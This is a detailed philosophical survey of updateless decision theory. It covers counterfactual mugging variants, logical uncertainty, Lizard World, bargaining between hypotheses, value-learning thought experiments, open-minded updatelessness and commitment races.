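An agent who keeps to her prior after losing one toss gives up $100. In his 2024 essay, Demski describes a version of the mugging in which she never stops paying. The predictor tells her that the coin landed tails, asks for $100, and gets it. A week later he asks for another $100 for the same toss. He will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would also have come every week and given her $10,000 each time a simulation of her after tails gave up the $100.

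By the prior, each week's payment is worth the same $4,950 as before. Demski assumes that utility is proportional to money and that the agent discounts later weeks enough to keep the total finite. Paying in only some weeks is worth something between always paying and never paying, so under UDT she always pays. This costs her $5,200 a year and never brings her anything.

Demski expects many readers to feel comfortable about paying in the first week and foolish by the hundredth, when the agent has handed over $10,000. But the agent learns nothing relevant between those two weeks. An updating agent refuses on the first visit, because she already knows everything she will ever know about the toss. Dai, commenting on Demski's essay, thinks UDT handles the repeated case well. Another commenter compares it to a single mugging in which the predictor asks for a recurring payment. Demski later conceded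 that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him. Still, the repetition shows that the prior-consistency rule puts no limit on how much an agent may lose for the sake of a branch she knows is unreal.

If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, a policy of paying would earn the agent about $4,950 a week on average in the actual world. Even an updating agent who had just seen tails would have a reason to pay if her answers today and in later weeks came from the same reasoning, because some of the later tosses will land heads. With a single coin, her answers are linked just as closely, but none of them can earn her $10,000.

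### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Demski next replaces the coin with a digit of pi, and readers who would pay forever after a coin toss may hesitate at this step. Nesov had proposed a single mugging of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a 2009 sequel to the original post. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, he would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid in the even case. She would now be paying to gain $10,000 in a case where arithmetic gives a different result.

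An agent is logically uncertain if she doesn't know something that follows from what she accepts. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) opens with a request for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit, but nobody can produce it, and someone who had to bet would sensibly treat odd and even as equally likely. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, since it describes an agent who has already worked everything out and so gives every logical truth a probability of one.

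*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for treating the digit like the coin. An AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program that will face the mugging and be able to compute it. All that matters is whether the program pays, so writing it amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, so the AI writes a program that pays, even though the digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. The post infers that an AI that bets on mathematics at all needs a prior over mathematical statements that it must never revise. It calls this startling, because the AI would have to keep accepting bargains on behalf of copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

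As with other kinds of binding, this gives the AI a good reason to write such a program. But the program knows the digit, so it has much less reason to agree with the AI that wrote it.

### Ignoring one fact of arithmetic

After a real coin toss, the predictor can find out what the agent would have done by simulating her with the input "tails", since nothing she knows contradicts it. This is harder with a digit of pi, because she can calculate it. Suppose the digit is odd and the predictor wants to know what she would have done if it had been even. If he tells a simulated agent that it is even and she calculates it, she will find that it is odd and conclude that he is lying or that she is in a simulation.

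Nesov's solution is for the predictor to edit her code. Suppose her program computes the digit, tests whether it is odd, and pays only if it is. The predictor replaces the result of the test with "not odd" and runs the rest unchanged. The altered program doesn't pay, so he gives her nothing. In a comment, Dai asks what the predictor would do with a number like 0 instead of a remote digit, since the predictor would have to work out how the agent would behave if 0 were odd. Dai concludes that such questions have no objective answer, even for the digit, and that the result depends on how the predictor's own program makes the edit. Nesov thinks the two cases differ in degree, because knowledge of a remote digit is in one part of the agent's mind, where the predictor can alter it, while the evenness of 0 affects almost everything she knows about numbers.

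Even a remote digit of pi may be hard to isolate. An agent can compute pi by many methods, so if a predictor tampers with only one of them, she can catch the tampering by comparing results. If he tampers with all of them, he also changes whatever else she uses those methods for.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from 2013, describes one attempt to say what an agent should believe if she ignores such facts. Every complete theory of mathematics, even one that contradicts itself, gets a "quality" between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. Each statement then gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. This gives false statements about pi definite scores, but the method has trouble when the predictor must evaluate a claim like "if the digit were different, the agent would pay."

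In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a commenter points out that one can prove both that the agent pays and that she refuses if one falsely assumes the digit is even, and suggests that the predictor should believe whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. Another commenter asks why an agent should lose money merely because the digit's value happens to have a very short proof.

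Until somebody answers these questions, "the prior-optimal policy" has no definite meaning for an agent who is supposed to ignore logical facts. She can't ignore all of mathematics, since she needs it to work out that paying is worth $4,950, so someone has to decide which facts she ignores along with the digit.

One can avoid most of this difficulty by arranging the timing carefully. In one commenter's version, nobody can compute the digit today and everybody can tomorrow. Today the predictor estimates how likely the agent is to pay if the digit turns out to be odd. Tomorrow he gives her $10 with that probability if the digit is even, and asks her for $1 if it is odd. By today's probabilities, a reliable payer can expect

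$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$10-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$1=\$4.50$$

Here the predictor never has to imagine false arithmetic, so logical mugging can be perfectly clear. It is then the same problem as the coin toss.

### Lizard World

Demski thinks a different example is more persuasive than the weekly visits. Suppose an agent's prior gave a 50% chance that she would end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. The agent finds herself on Earth, where the predictor tells her about the coin and asks for $100. Under UDT she refuses if the lizards' reward is large enough, even though she can see that she isn't in Lizard World.

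Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and *L* the reward there. If she faces one mugging on Earth, she refuses when

$$\varepsilon L>(1-\varepsilon)\times\$4{,}950$$

At even odds, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If the prior gave Lizard World a one-in-a-million chance, the reward would have to be about $4.95 billion. Because Lizard World is imaginary, the reward can easily be set that high.

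The lizards resemble No-mega, who pays people for refusing Omega, but Demski uses them to criticise how people apply UDT. Someone who says that UDT pays the mugger has copied the agent's prior from the description of the problem. A real agent would have started with a much broader prior and learned from experience that it was facing a mugging. UDT would then pay only if nothing else in that broad prior outweighed the $4,950. Demski finds this implausible for priors such as the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more to those with shorter descriptions. An agent needs a prior like this to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such priors include many hypotheses that contain lizards.

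A commenter objects that there may be just as many worlds that punish updating, so that the effects cancel. Demski accepts that he overstated the problem. But he doubts that everything cancels, and he still expects such an agent to act often more on possibilities we would call delusional than on what it knows about its own branch.

As with the possible fraud in Bomb, the prior-consistency rule binds the agent even when she has overwhelming evidence that nobody is responding to her policy. It also doesn't reliably lead to the behaviour its defenders admire, since an agent who turns the predictor away because of the lizards is following her prior-optimal policy perfectly.

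### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would make an agent eventually accept what it has observed. Let *P*₀ be its prior and *P*ₙ the result of updating that prior on the first *n* observations.

Under "Learning-UDT", for every *n* there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to *P*ₙ. This includes *P*₀, so apart from some early behaviour the agent must act as ordinary UDT would with its original prior. The same decisions must eventually be optimal under each updated prior as well.

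Under "Eventual Learning", the agent at time *t* follows UDT with the prior *P*ₓ, where *x* = *f*(*t*). The function *f* can lag far behind *t*, but it grows without limit, so every observation eventually counts. This condition doesn't require the agent to keep agreeing with *P*₀. Demski says that an agent satisfies Learning-UDT if it meets this condition and follows UDT.

An agent facing the weekly mugging can satisfy Eventual Learning but not Learning-UDT. Suppose its first observation is that the coin landed tails. The best policy is to pay every week according to *P*₀ and to refuse every week according to *P*₁. No agent can do both, so none can satisfy Learning-UDT here. An agent can satisfy Eventual Learning by paying until it takes the toss into account and refusing from then on. If it starts refusing after a year, it pays 52 times and loses $5,200. Learning-UDT therefore restricts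 priors, ruling out those that give non-negligible probability to one branch affecting another for ever.

Eventual Learning doesn't constrain how fast the agent should learn. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, the agent updates on everything at once and refuses even the first request. Demski wants slower learning, so that an agent who meets many predictors with fresh coins will learn to pay them. He uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and doesn't present it as a requirement of rationality. He considers it an open problem whether there is a rich prior with which ordinary UDT would satisfy Learning-UDT.

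The imaginary opponent in Demski's essay, who warned that updating creates an incentive to become updateless, also rejects the restriction on priors. He argues that an agent whose prior rules out lasting links between branches is deluded unless reality rules them out too. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that endless muggings or lizards are possible. He compares the restriction to learning theory's assumption that the world contains no traps, or irreversible mistakes. Nobody believes this assumption, but an agent that might meet a deadly trap at any moment can't rationally explore. Demski also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many links between branches at a time, in which case the restriction might not need to be assumed separately.

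The comparison with traps explains why a theorist would make the assumption, but it doesn't answer the opponent. An agent whose prior contains lasting links can't drop them just because they make learning difficult.

### Letting the branches bargain

Another way to limit the payments is to treat the branches as parties to a negotiation, an idea Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal.

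Suppose the predictor will make only five requests and the agent starts with $500. Demski assumes that each branch would have nothing if the negotiations failed, so the product to maximise is the product of their final wealth.

| Requests accepted | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| **1** | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| **2** | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
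| **3** | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| **4** | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| **5** | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best number of payments is two, which gives an average of $10,400. An agent who maximised expected money under the prior would make all five, for an average of $25,250.

Demski points out that a bargain can give the two sides of a fair coin unequal weights, and these figures show how unequal they can be. If the agent values money linearly and gives heads a fixed weight, she will accept either all the requests or none, unless the weight is exactly 1/101, which makes every number of payments equally good. So a fixed weight permits two payments only if it is equivalent to giving the fair coin about a 1% chance of landing heads.

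The answer also depends heavily on what happens if the branches fail to agree. Demski sets this fallback at $0, but an agent who refuses keeps her $500. If the fallback is $500 in each branch, every payment leaves the tails branch worse off than no deal, so it has no reason to accept even one. Demski acknowledges this problem in the original mugging, where the heads branch has nothing to offer in return. He asks the reader to imagine that the payments are part of some larger bargain between hypotheses. That could justify a few payments, but the number would depend on the terms of the larger bargain.

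### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's follow-up essay the next year, *Geometric UDT*, turns the bargaining idea into a concrete proposal. Its main example, which grew out of the comments on the first essay, is an AI system that has to learn what humans value. Before building it, people have narrowed the answer down to two equally likely possibilities, puppies or rainbows. The system will find out which is right within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Each is worth nothing if humans value the other.

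An updateless system can still act on what it learns instead of always making rainbows, as the middle column of the table shows. By the prior, making whatever humans turn out to value is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, and always making rainbows is worth only 50.

| Policy | If each hypothesis values only its own world | If each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **Always make rainbows** | 50 | 100 |
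| **Always make puppies** | 45 | 90 |
| **Make what humans value** | 95 | 95 |
| **Make what humans don't value** | 0 | 95 |

The only change in the right-hand column is that people care as much about what is made in the other possible world as in their own. People who value puppies, for example, also want puppies made in the world where humans value rainbows. If humans value rainbows, a policy of always making them is worth 100 for the actual world and another 100 for the other one. The prior gives this case probability ½, so the policy's expected value is ½ × 200 = 100, which is 5 more than learning. An updateless system will therefore make rainbows even after it discovers that humans love puppies.

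Diffractor calls hypotheses of this sort "nosy neighbours". *Geometric UDT* explains how someone could value what happens in a world that isn't real. Someone in one world might run a detailed simulation of the other. Mathematics also contains descriptions of both worlds, or good approximations to them, and a person can care about mathematical structures. For example, someone has nosy values if they care what happens in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, including in patterns that nobody ever runs.

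Demski's remedy is to have the two hypotheses bargain, with an updating agent's policy as the fallback. In the nosy case, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Neither can gain unless the other loses, because any change that produces more puppies across the two worlds produces fewer rainbows. The system therefore keeps making what humans actually value. Where both hypotheses could gain from a trade, the bargain would allow it.

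This proposal has trouble when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because no change can help both. The product of their gains then can't rise above zero, even if a change would benefit every other hypothesis. In a broad enough set, every hypothesis has an opposite. Demski suggests that the policy may have to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that is very likely to include human values.

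One commenter doubts that there was a problem to fix, and argues that if it makes no difference under either hypothesis which universe we end up in, there is no point in finding out, and the system should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski replies that this would be right if a half-and-half mixture described what people want. But if the mixture describes their uncertainty about their true values, they should prefer whatever serves those values, and he maintains that his proposal does so better, whatever those values are.

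The numbers don't support that claim. If people truly value puppies, learning gives them 90 and always making rainbows gives them nothing. If they value rainbows in both worlds, learning gives them 100 and always making rainbows gives them 200. Demski's policy never leaves them worse off than an updating system would, but it isn't better than the updateless one in both cases. It protects them from a terrible result if the less favoured hypothesis turns out to be true. People may reasonably give up 5 points of expected value for that protection, but wanting it is a reason for caution and doesn't prove that they will be better off.

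### Does updating avoid the trouble?

Dai objects that lizards are not a special problem for UDT, because a Bayesian who updates on everything can also have a bad prior. She might be confident that a God who never intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all her life. Dai thinks a reasonable prior would give such gods, and presumably lizards, little weight. On this view, which priors are reasonable is a question for philosophy and has little to do with learning.

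Demski replies that an updating agent has more remedies than UDT. Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, and a preference for simple hypotheses can keep it low unless there is good reason to raise it. The agent's designers can also correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. For UDT, only the original weight of Lizard World matters, and neither evidence nor feedback from designers can reduce it. A preference for simplicity may not help much either, since Lizard World may be quite simple to describe.

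The first of these remedies doesn't help with Dai's apple example, because a God who never intervenes leaves no evidence. But that God is a hypothesis about the world the agent lives in, and she can't tell whether it is true, whereas she can refute Lizard World by looking out of the window. Both kinds of agent can be wrong about what they can't observe, but a UDT agent can also let a hypothesis she has observed to be false govern her actions. Demski is right that this is worse, though a defender of UDT will say that it is what makes paying the mugger possible.

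Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepts in a comment that no agent can keep perfectly to its prior and also learn. Kosoy thinks an agent should stick to its prior about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent would pay every week for the lost coin toss, but would stop paying for the digit of pi once it knew the digit. A major advantage of this view is that nobody has to say what an agent would believe if arithmetic were different.

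It also has drawbacks. The AI that writes a program before it can compute the digit still wants the program to pay. If it foresees the mugging, it can bind the program to pay, but a program that simply learns about logic will refuse. Logic and physics can also be hard to separate. One commenter imagines a fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Until the agent solves the problem, her ignorance of what is in the safe feels just like her ignorance of the answer. Learning about logic also doesn't remove the lizards, because whether they exist is not a question of logic. Kosoy believes that a fuller version of the view, which requires an agent's losses from not knowing the best policy to become negligible over time, implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not proved it.

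Martín Soto, whose conversations with Demski contributed to the first essay, doubts that any general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski hopes that an agent can safely update on which beliefs it endorses, but a predictor could punish that update as easily as any other. Soto recommends studying particular human priors and the environment we live in, rather than looking for a universal formula. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that you should be updateless if all you want is to maximise expected value by some prior, but that updateless agents in complex environments probably do worse on average, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

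Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes the useful kinds of updating, as long as his theory behaves fairly sensibly when somebody does. In repeated cases, he would accept the predictor's offer a limited number of times, to get some of the benefit of updating and some of the benefit of not updating. Soto answers that this only divides the decisions between the two approaches, because in each decision the agent either uses what it has learned or doesn't.

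Soto seems right that no procedure is safe in every possible environment, since we can always invent a predictor who punishes it. But this counts equally against a rule that forbids all departures from the prior. If an agent must judge which predictors it is likely to meet, it would be strange to forbid it from using its experience to do so.

### Trusting one's own prior

Demski imagines an opponent who says that a UDT agent gives up value in its own branch only for a good reason, namely a larger gain in another branch. Demski answers, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'." The gain is larger according to the prior. If the prior gives half its weight to lizards, the agent has a prior reason to please them, but it's hard to see why someone on Earth should consider that a good reason.

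The opponent replies that an agent must trust its prior, which it considers the most accurate description of reality it can give. He cites Ben Levinstein's result that an agent judging possible beliefs by their usefulness for its later decisions will generally rate its own beliefs highest.

Demski objects that this holds only for rival beliefs that the agent can write down in full. I can think that a better-informed friend's beliefs are more accurate than mine without knowing what they are. I can think the same about my own future beliefs. The "reflection principle" expresses this kind of trust:

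$$P_A(X\mid P_B(X)=y)=y$$

Here *P*_A is the agent's present probability function and *P*_B is the one it trusts. If the agent learns that *P*_B gives *X* a probability of *y*, it adopts that probability.

The opponent points out that the agent's own prior already says how to respond on learning the other beliefs, so the agent never needs to change its prior. Demski answers that the trusted beliefs may be too large and detailed for the agent to represent every way they might turn out. But he worries that this answer makes updating look like just a shortcut for agents with too little computing power, and leaves UDT as the ideal.

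So Demski offers another argument. Suppose we knew the correct human utility function and could build a machine that follows UDT, but still had to give it a prior. If the prior were too broad, the machine would sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in. If the prior already included too much knowledge, the machine might refuse trades between branches that we would want it to make. The opponent suggests giving it exactly our own prior, but we don't know precisely what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the other, and the machine will be able to tell which is ours. The opponent agrees that it should learn the answer and act on it. Demski then uses this concession against the opponent, since we too are still working out which prior to use. He thinks it is more accurate to say that we are unsure which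 beliefs we ought to endorse than that we are unsure what our own beliefs are.

A commenter shows that uncertainty about the right prior isn't enough to make this argument work. Of two envelopes, one contains $100 and the other will cost whoever opens it $10,000. A long calculation can reveal which is which. A machine whose prior is that the calculation picks out the envelope with the $100 will do the calculation and open that envelope. If it has no time to calculate, it will leave both alone, because opening one at random loses $4,950 on average. The machine is following ordinary UDT, and it learns what it needs to know. Demski's reply depends on nosy neighbours, because if what happens under each candidate neither matters to nor affects the other, following the prior already leads the machine to act on what it discovers.

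Where the branches do affect one another, Demski's argument is a serious objection to the prior-consistency rule. The rule requires an agent never to depart from what her prior recommends, which assumes that she has a definite prior and still endorses it. If she is unsure which prior to endorse, the rule doesn't determine which one she should follow. Subjunctive dependence doesn't determine this either, because it doesn't fix the weights of the branches. The tiling theorems sketched by Demski and colleagues don't help, because they evaluate every rewrite by the agent's existing prior.

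A defender of UDT could answer that the agent should first find the right prior and then always follow it. Demski's own standard for a good prior strengthens this answer, perhaps more than he would like. He regards a coin as fair if the toss belongs naturally to a series in which heads comes up about half the time, with no other pattern he can exploit. A distant digit of pi passes the same test for anyone who can't compute it. Lizard World doesn't belong to any such series, so an agent may well decide that giving it a prior probability of one half was a mistake.

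But the coin in the weekly mugging was fair, and an agent who gave heads a probability of one half has nothing to correct. Doubts about her prior therefore can't justify sending the predictor away after a year. If she is right to send him away, it is because a branch she knows didn't happen should no longer get any weight. She already knew on his first visit that it hadn't happened, so the same reason would have justified refusing him then.

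## A prior that left out the possibility that matters

The agent who pays every week knew from the start that the coin could land tails. But a prior can also leave out a possibility because the agent never thought of it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of such a possibility after committing to a plan.

Their example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. A predictor works out how Alice would respond to each of his possible moves, then makes the move that leads to the best outcome for him. Alice sees his move before making hers. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. She gets −1 if she swerves after he dares, and 0 if she dares after he swerves.

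Alice will dare if he swerves, so she only has to decide what she would do if he dared. If she would swerve, he foresees this and dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare, he foresees a crash and swerves, and she gets 0. As long as her prior contains only this kind of predictor, her best policy is to dare whatever he does, and she commits to it.

Then he dares, which according to her prior could not happen to someone with her policy. It now occurs to Alice that he may be a kind of predictor she had never conceived of, one who dares no matter what he expects her to do. Macé and colleagues call him "crazy", though he need not be irrational, since he might like crashing. The label also covers someone who dares because he has misread her.

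Let *c* be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to the crazy predictor at the outset. Her two policies are worth

$$U(\text{always dare})=-10c\qquad\qquad U(\text{swerve if he dares})=-1$$

If she always dares, the normal predictor swerves and the crazy one crashes into her. If she is willing to swerve, both kinds dare and she loses 1. Daring is therefore better than swerving when *c* is below 1/10 and worse when it is above. At *c* = ½, daring is worth −5.

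### Why Alice is not updating

Updating can remove possibilities but can't add any. Alice's old prior assigned the normal predictor a probability of one, so conditioning on an observation could never have lowered it. She can't even condition on the fact that he dared, because her prior assigned that a probability of zero given her policy.

Her policy nevertheless specified what she would do if he dared. The derivation allowed an agent to do anything after an observation of probability zero, but it assumed that her policy can't affect what she observes. Here it can, since he would certainly have dared if she had been willing to swerve. Her plan worked only because she was ready to dare even if he did, which her prior ruled out.

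So Alice has to write a new prior over a larger set of possibilities. She has also learned, in the ordinary way, that he dared, but if she stays updateless she doesn't use this as evidence about him. She asks how likely a crazy predictor should have seemed before anybody moved. If she updated on his daring, she would compare −10 with −1 and swerve, whatever *c* was, and a normal predictor who foresaw this would dare.

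By the new prior, the three ways of responding are worth:

| | *c* = 5% | *c* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the new possibility** | −0.5 | −5 |
| **Rewrite the prior and stay updateless** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Update** | −1 | −1 |

On average, rewriting the prior is never worse than the alternatives. But if *c* is 5% and Alice has just seen the predictor dare, rewriting her prior still has her drive into the crash. She can work out that this predictor is crazy, because a normal one would never dare against someone disposed to dare. As in Bomb, she accepts a loss she can see coming because her policy made it unlikely.

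### Closed and open minds

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores any growth in her awareness and keeps to her plan. This is dynamically consistent, but Macé and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable when her prior left out something important. She may also be left without instructions. If she discovers that the rules of the game forbid the move she had planned, she has to either find the nearest permitted plan or make an exception and think again.

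An open-minded updateless agent revises her prior whenever her awareness grows. She adopts the prior she now thinks she should have had at the start over everything she can now conceive of. In the version that Macé and colleagues prefer, which they call ex ante optimal, she then follows the best policy by that prior among those consistent with what she has already done. For example, if Alice has thrown her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer follow any policy that involves swerving.

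They also define an "unexploitable" agent, who revises her plan in the same way unless doing so would let somebody exploit her. In that case, she keeps to a plan that was acceptable before her awareness grew. In Chicken she behaves like the closed-minded agent and dares, even at *c* = ½. The two would differ if Alice, while driving home, realized that a bridge might be closed. Nobody gains from her taking another road, so the unexploitable agent can change her plan.

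LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, uses the name more broadly, for any approach that lets some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence. This definition would include Demski's proposals to let branches or hypotheses bargain.

### Who can exploit an open mind

Suppose a normal predictor foresees that Alice, on seeing him dare, will think of crazy predictors and give them a probability above 1/10. He then has good reason to dare. She swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against him. A closed-minded Alice can't be exploited this way, but being closed-minded doesn't protect her from a predictor who really is crazy.

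Macé and colleagues accept that their preferred agent is exploitable. But if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning and given them the same probability, she would have planned to swerve, and the normal predictor would still have dared, so she does no worse than a fully aware version of herself. In the discussion of the proposal, one of the three adds that open-mindedness only gives others an incentive to make you aware of things you would have wanted to know at the outset.

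This is too optimistic if the other player can choose what to reveal. Suppose Alice gives equal probability to every kind of predictor she can think of, a rule Macé and colleagues use as a deliberately unrealistic example. Suppose also that, besides the crazy kind, there are nine more kinds she hasn't thought of, all of whom would swerve if they foresaw that she would dare. A fully aware Alice would give the crazy kind 1/11, so daring would be worth about −0.91 and she would dare. But if her opponent makes her aware of only the crazy kind, she gives it ½ and swerves. She would have wanted to hear about all ten new kinds or none of them. The claim about incentives holds for full awareness, which an agent who becomes aware of possibilities one at a time doesn't have.

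An open-minded agent might prefer to close her mind. Macé and colleagues think she would need at least one of three reasons: staying open takes more computation, it might lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or other agents respond differently to open and closed minds. For instance, others might find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. That would also violate the fairness assumptions behind the tiling theorems, under which only outward behaviour matters.

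### Would a catch-all have been enough?

One commenter doubts that Alice needs a new theory, because she could have known that her model was imperfect and set aside some probability for "none of the above". This would make her more careful. But if she sets aside 5% and assumes that daring would end in a crash whenever the catch-all is true, committing to dare is still worth −0.5, so she commits. If she later thinks of the crazy predictor and decides that he should have had a probability of 50%, she still has to choose which of the two probabilities to act on.

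A participant in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* similarly argues that an agent can help itself by including in its prior the possibility that the prior is missing a great deal, "but eventually your prior needs to end", and this happens well before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also doubt that a catch-all is well defined. "None of the above" has to mean everything outside the possibilities the agent can describe, so she seems to need to grasp the complete set, including the parts she can't describe. They concede that people have beliefs about many things they can't state precisely, and may well have beliefs about a catch-all, but they find it unproved that rationality requires such beliefs. A theorist could instead describe Alice from outside, as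 giving zero probability to everything she hasn't thought of, which makes the catch-all clear to the theorist but doesn't let Alice use it.

### How beliefs should change when awareness grows

If there were an agreed rule for revising beliefs after a new possibility turns up, Alice's new prior would at least be tied to her old one. The best-known candidate comes from the economists Karni and Vierø, who call it Reverse Bayesianism. Several philosophers have endorsed versions of it. For any two incompatible basic propositions *A* and *B* that the agent already had in mind and gave some probability to, it requires

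$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

where *P* is her probability function before her awareness grows and *P*⁺ the one after. A filmgoer may think that tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and that it must be a thriller or a comedy. If it then strikes her that it could be a drama, she should still think German twice as likely as French.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule works in the restricted settings its defenders had in mind, but argue that rationality doesn't require it in general. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never crossed your mind. You now reasonably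 think an affair less likely, relative to warm friendship, than you did before. Likewise, when physicists first heard of special relativity, they changed their relative confidence in older claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

In those examples, the person discovers a possibility she had overlooked. The rule can also fail when she only divides up the possibilities she already had. Suppose the filmgoer realises that a film's language can be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she now thinks a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than she did before.

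A defender could split each case into two steps, a growth in awareness that leaves the ratios unchanged and then separate learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd because nothing would prompt it. They also consider a weaker rule, on which the agent keeps her old probabilities conditional on the truth lying among her old possibilities. This rule fails for the filmgoer who divides up her possibilities. She is certain of that condition, so the rule would let none of her old probabilities change. They leave open whether it holds when someone adds a possibility. They think the problem is that a new possibility can change how a person understands all the old ones, so no clear line separates the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't.

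Even if Reverse Bayesianism were correct, it wouldn't determine what Alice should do. Suppose she had given cautious normal predictors a probability of two thirds and bold ones one third. If she now gives the crazy kind 5%, the others become about 63% and 32%, and if she gives it 50%, they become about 33% and 17%. Both priors preserve the ratio of two to one, but she dares under one and swerves under the other. Her choice depends only on *c*, which the rule doesn't directly constrain.

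### Racing to commit

An agent could avoid much of this trouble by thinking longer before committing. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why she may feel unable to wait. It considers agents who look only at the consequences of their acts and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect it to work and give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

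"First" here means before a player has worked out, through her own reasoning, what the other has done, whatever the order in time. An agent who thinks hard about her opponent may work out that he has committed to daring, and then she will want to swerve. If she has already committed, the discovery won't change what she does. Adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once, so these agents have a reason to adopt one early, while they still know very little.

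The danger is that both drivers will commit. Suppose both have Alice's payoffs, and each expects to end up swerving if she waits, for a payoff of −1. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed, in which case committing too would lead to a crash. Committing then has an expected payoff of −0.5, which is better than −1, so both commit and both get −10. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Kokotajlo had resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't bind.

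Macé and colleagues offer open-mindedness partly as a remedy for the pressure to commit early. An agent who feels that pressure can commit and keep thinking, because she will judge her commitments by the prior of a more aware self. Kokotajlo doubts that this ends the race to commit early. If Alice swerves once she thinks crazy predictors are likely enough, normal predictors have a reason to make themselves crazy so that she will take the possibility seriously.

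Using the prior carefully weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Let *f* be the share of opponents who would dare whatever Alice's policy was, and suppose others make themselves crazy only because they expect her to swerve. If her policy is to dare, this second group gains nothing by becoming crazy and doesn't, so daring is worth −10*f*. If *f* is 5% and another 60% are in the second group, daring is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she should dare. She would be wrong to swerve because of the combined 65%. But *f* also includes anyone who committed himself after guessing what most drivers are like, before he knew anything about Alice. She has to estimate how many such people there are, and the race gives everybody a reason to become one of them.

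### How far back does the prior lie?

Alice's prior dates from the start of the game, but updatelessness doesn't require that starting point, and her best act depends on which one she uses. Suppose that in complete ignorance she would give the two kinds of predictor equal probability. By that prior, she should be willing to swerve. Suppose that after learning a few facts about drivers she would think only one in fifty is crazy. By that prior, daring is worth −0.2 and she should dare. If she also takes into account that this driver has just dared, her best act is again to swerve.

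After a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists, Wyeth reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that they disagree about how early a prior an agent should plan from. Wyeth takes the strong and perhaps original view to be "as early as possible", even before the agent existed, in case somebody studied its code when deciding whether to create it. An agent planning from that point would know only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth thinks this would greatly magnify any fault in its prior, and doubts that any prior short of near-perfect knowledge would be safe.

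A more moderate view starts from the agent's beliefs at its creation or soon afterwards, when it knows some basic facts about its world. But the agent could simply make its commitments then, so it may not need a special decision theory. Wyeth answers that no real agent can think through every useful commitment at its creation, and updatelessness lets it act later as though it had. But if the theory allows for limited thinking, it is natural to have the agent plan from its early beliefs about mathematics as well, and it may then follow a foolish strategy forever because of an early mathematical mistake.

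Wyeth prefers an agent that chooses its policies by EDT, using everything it knows at the time. Such an agent would do well against predictors it had anticipated, but it would still be in danger if it could rewrite itself at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* takes the builder's point of view and recommends agents that keep updating at least until they are smarter and better informed than their makers.

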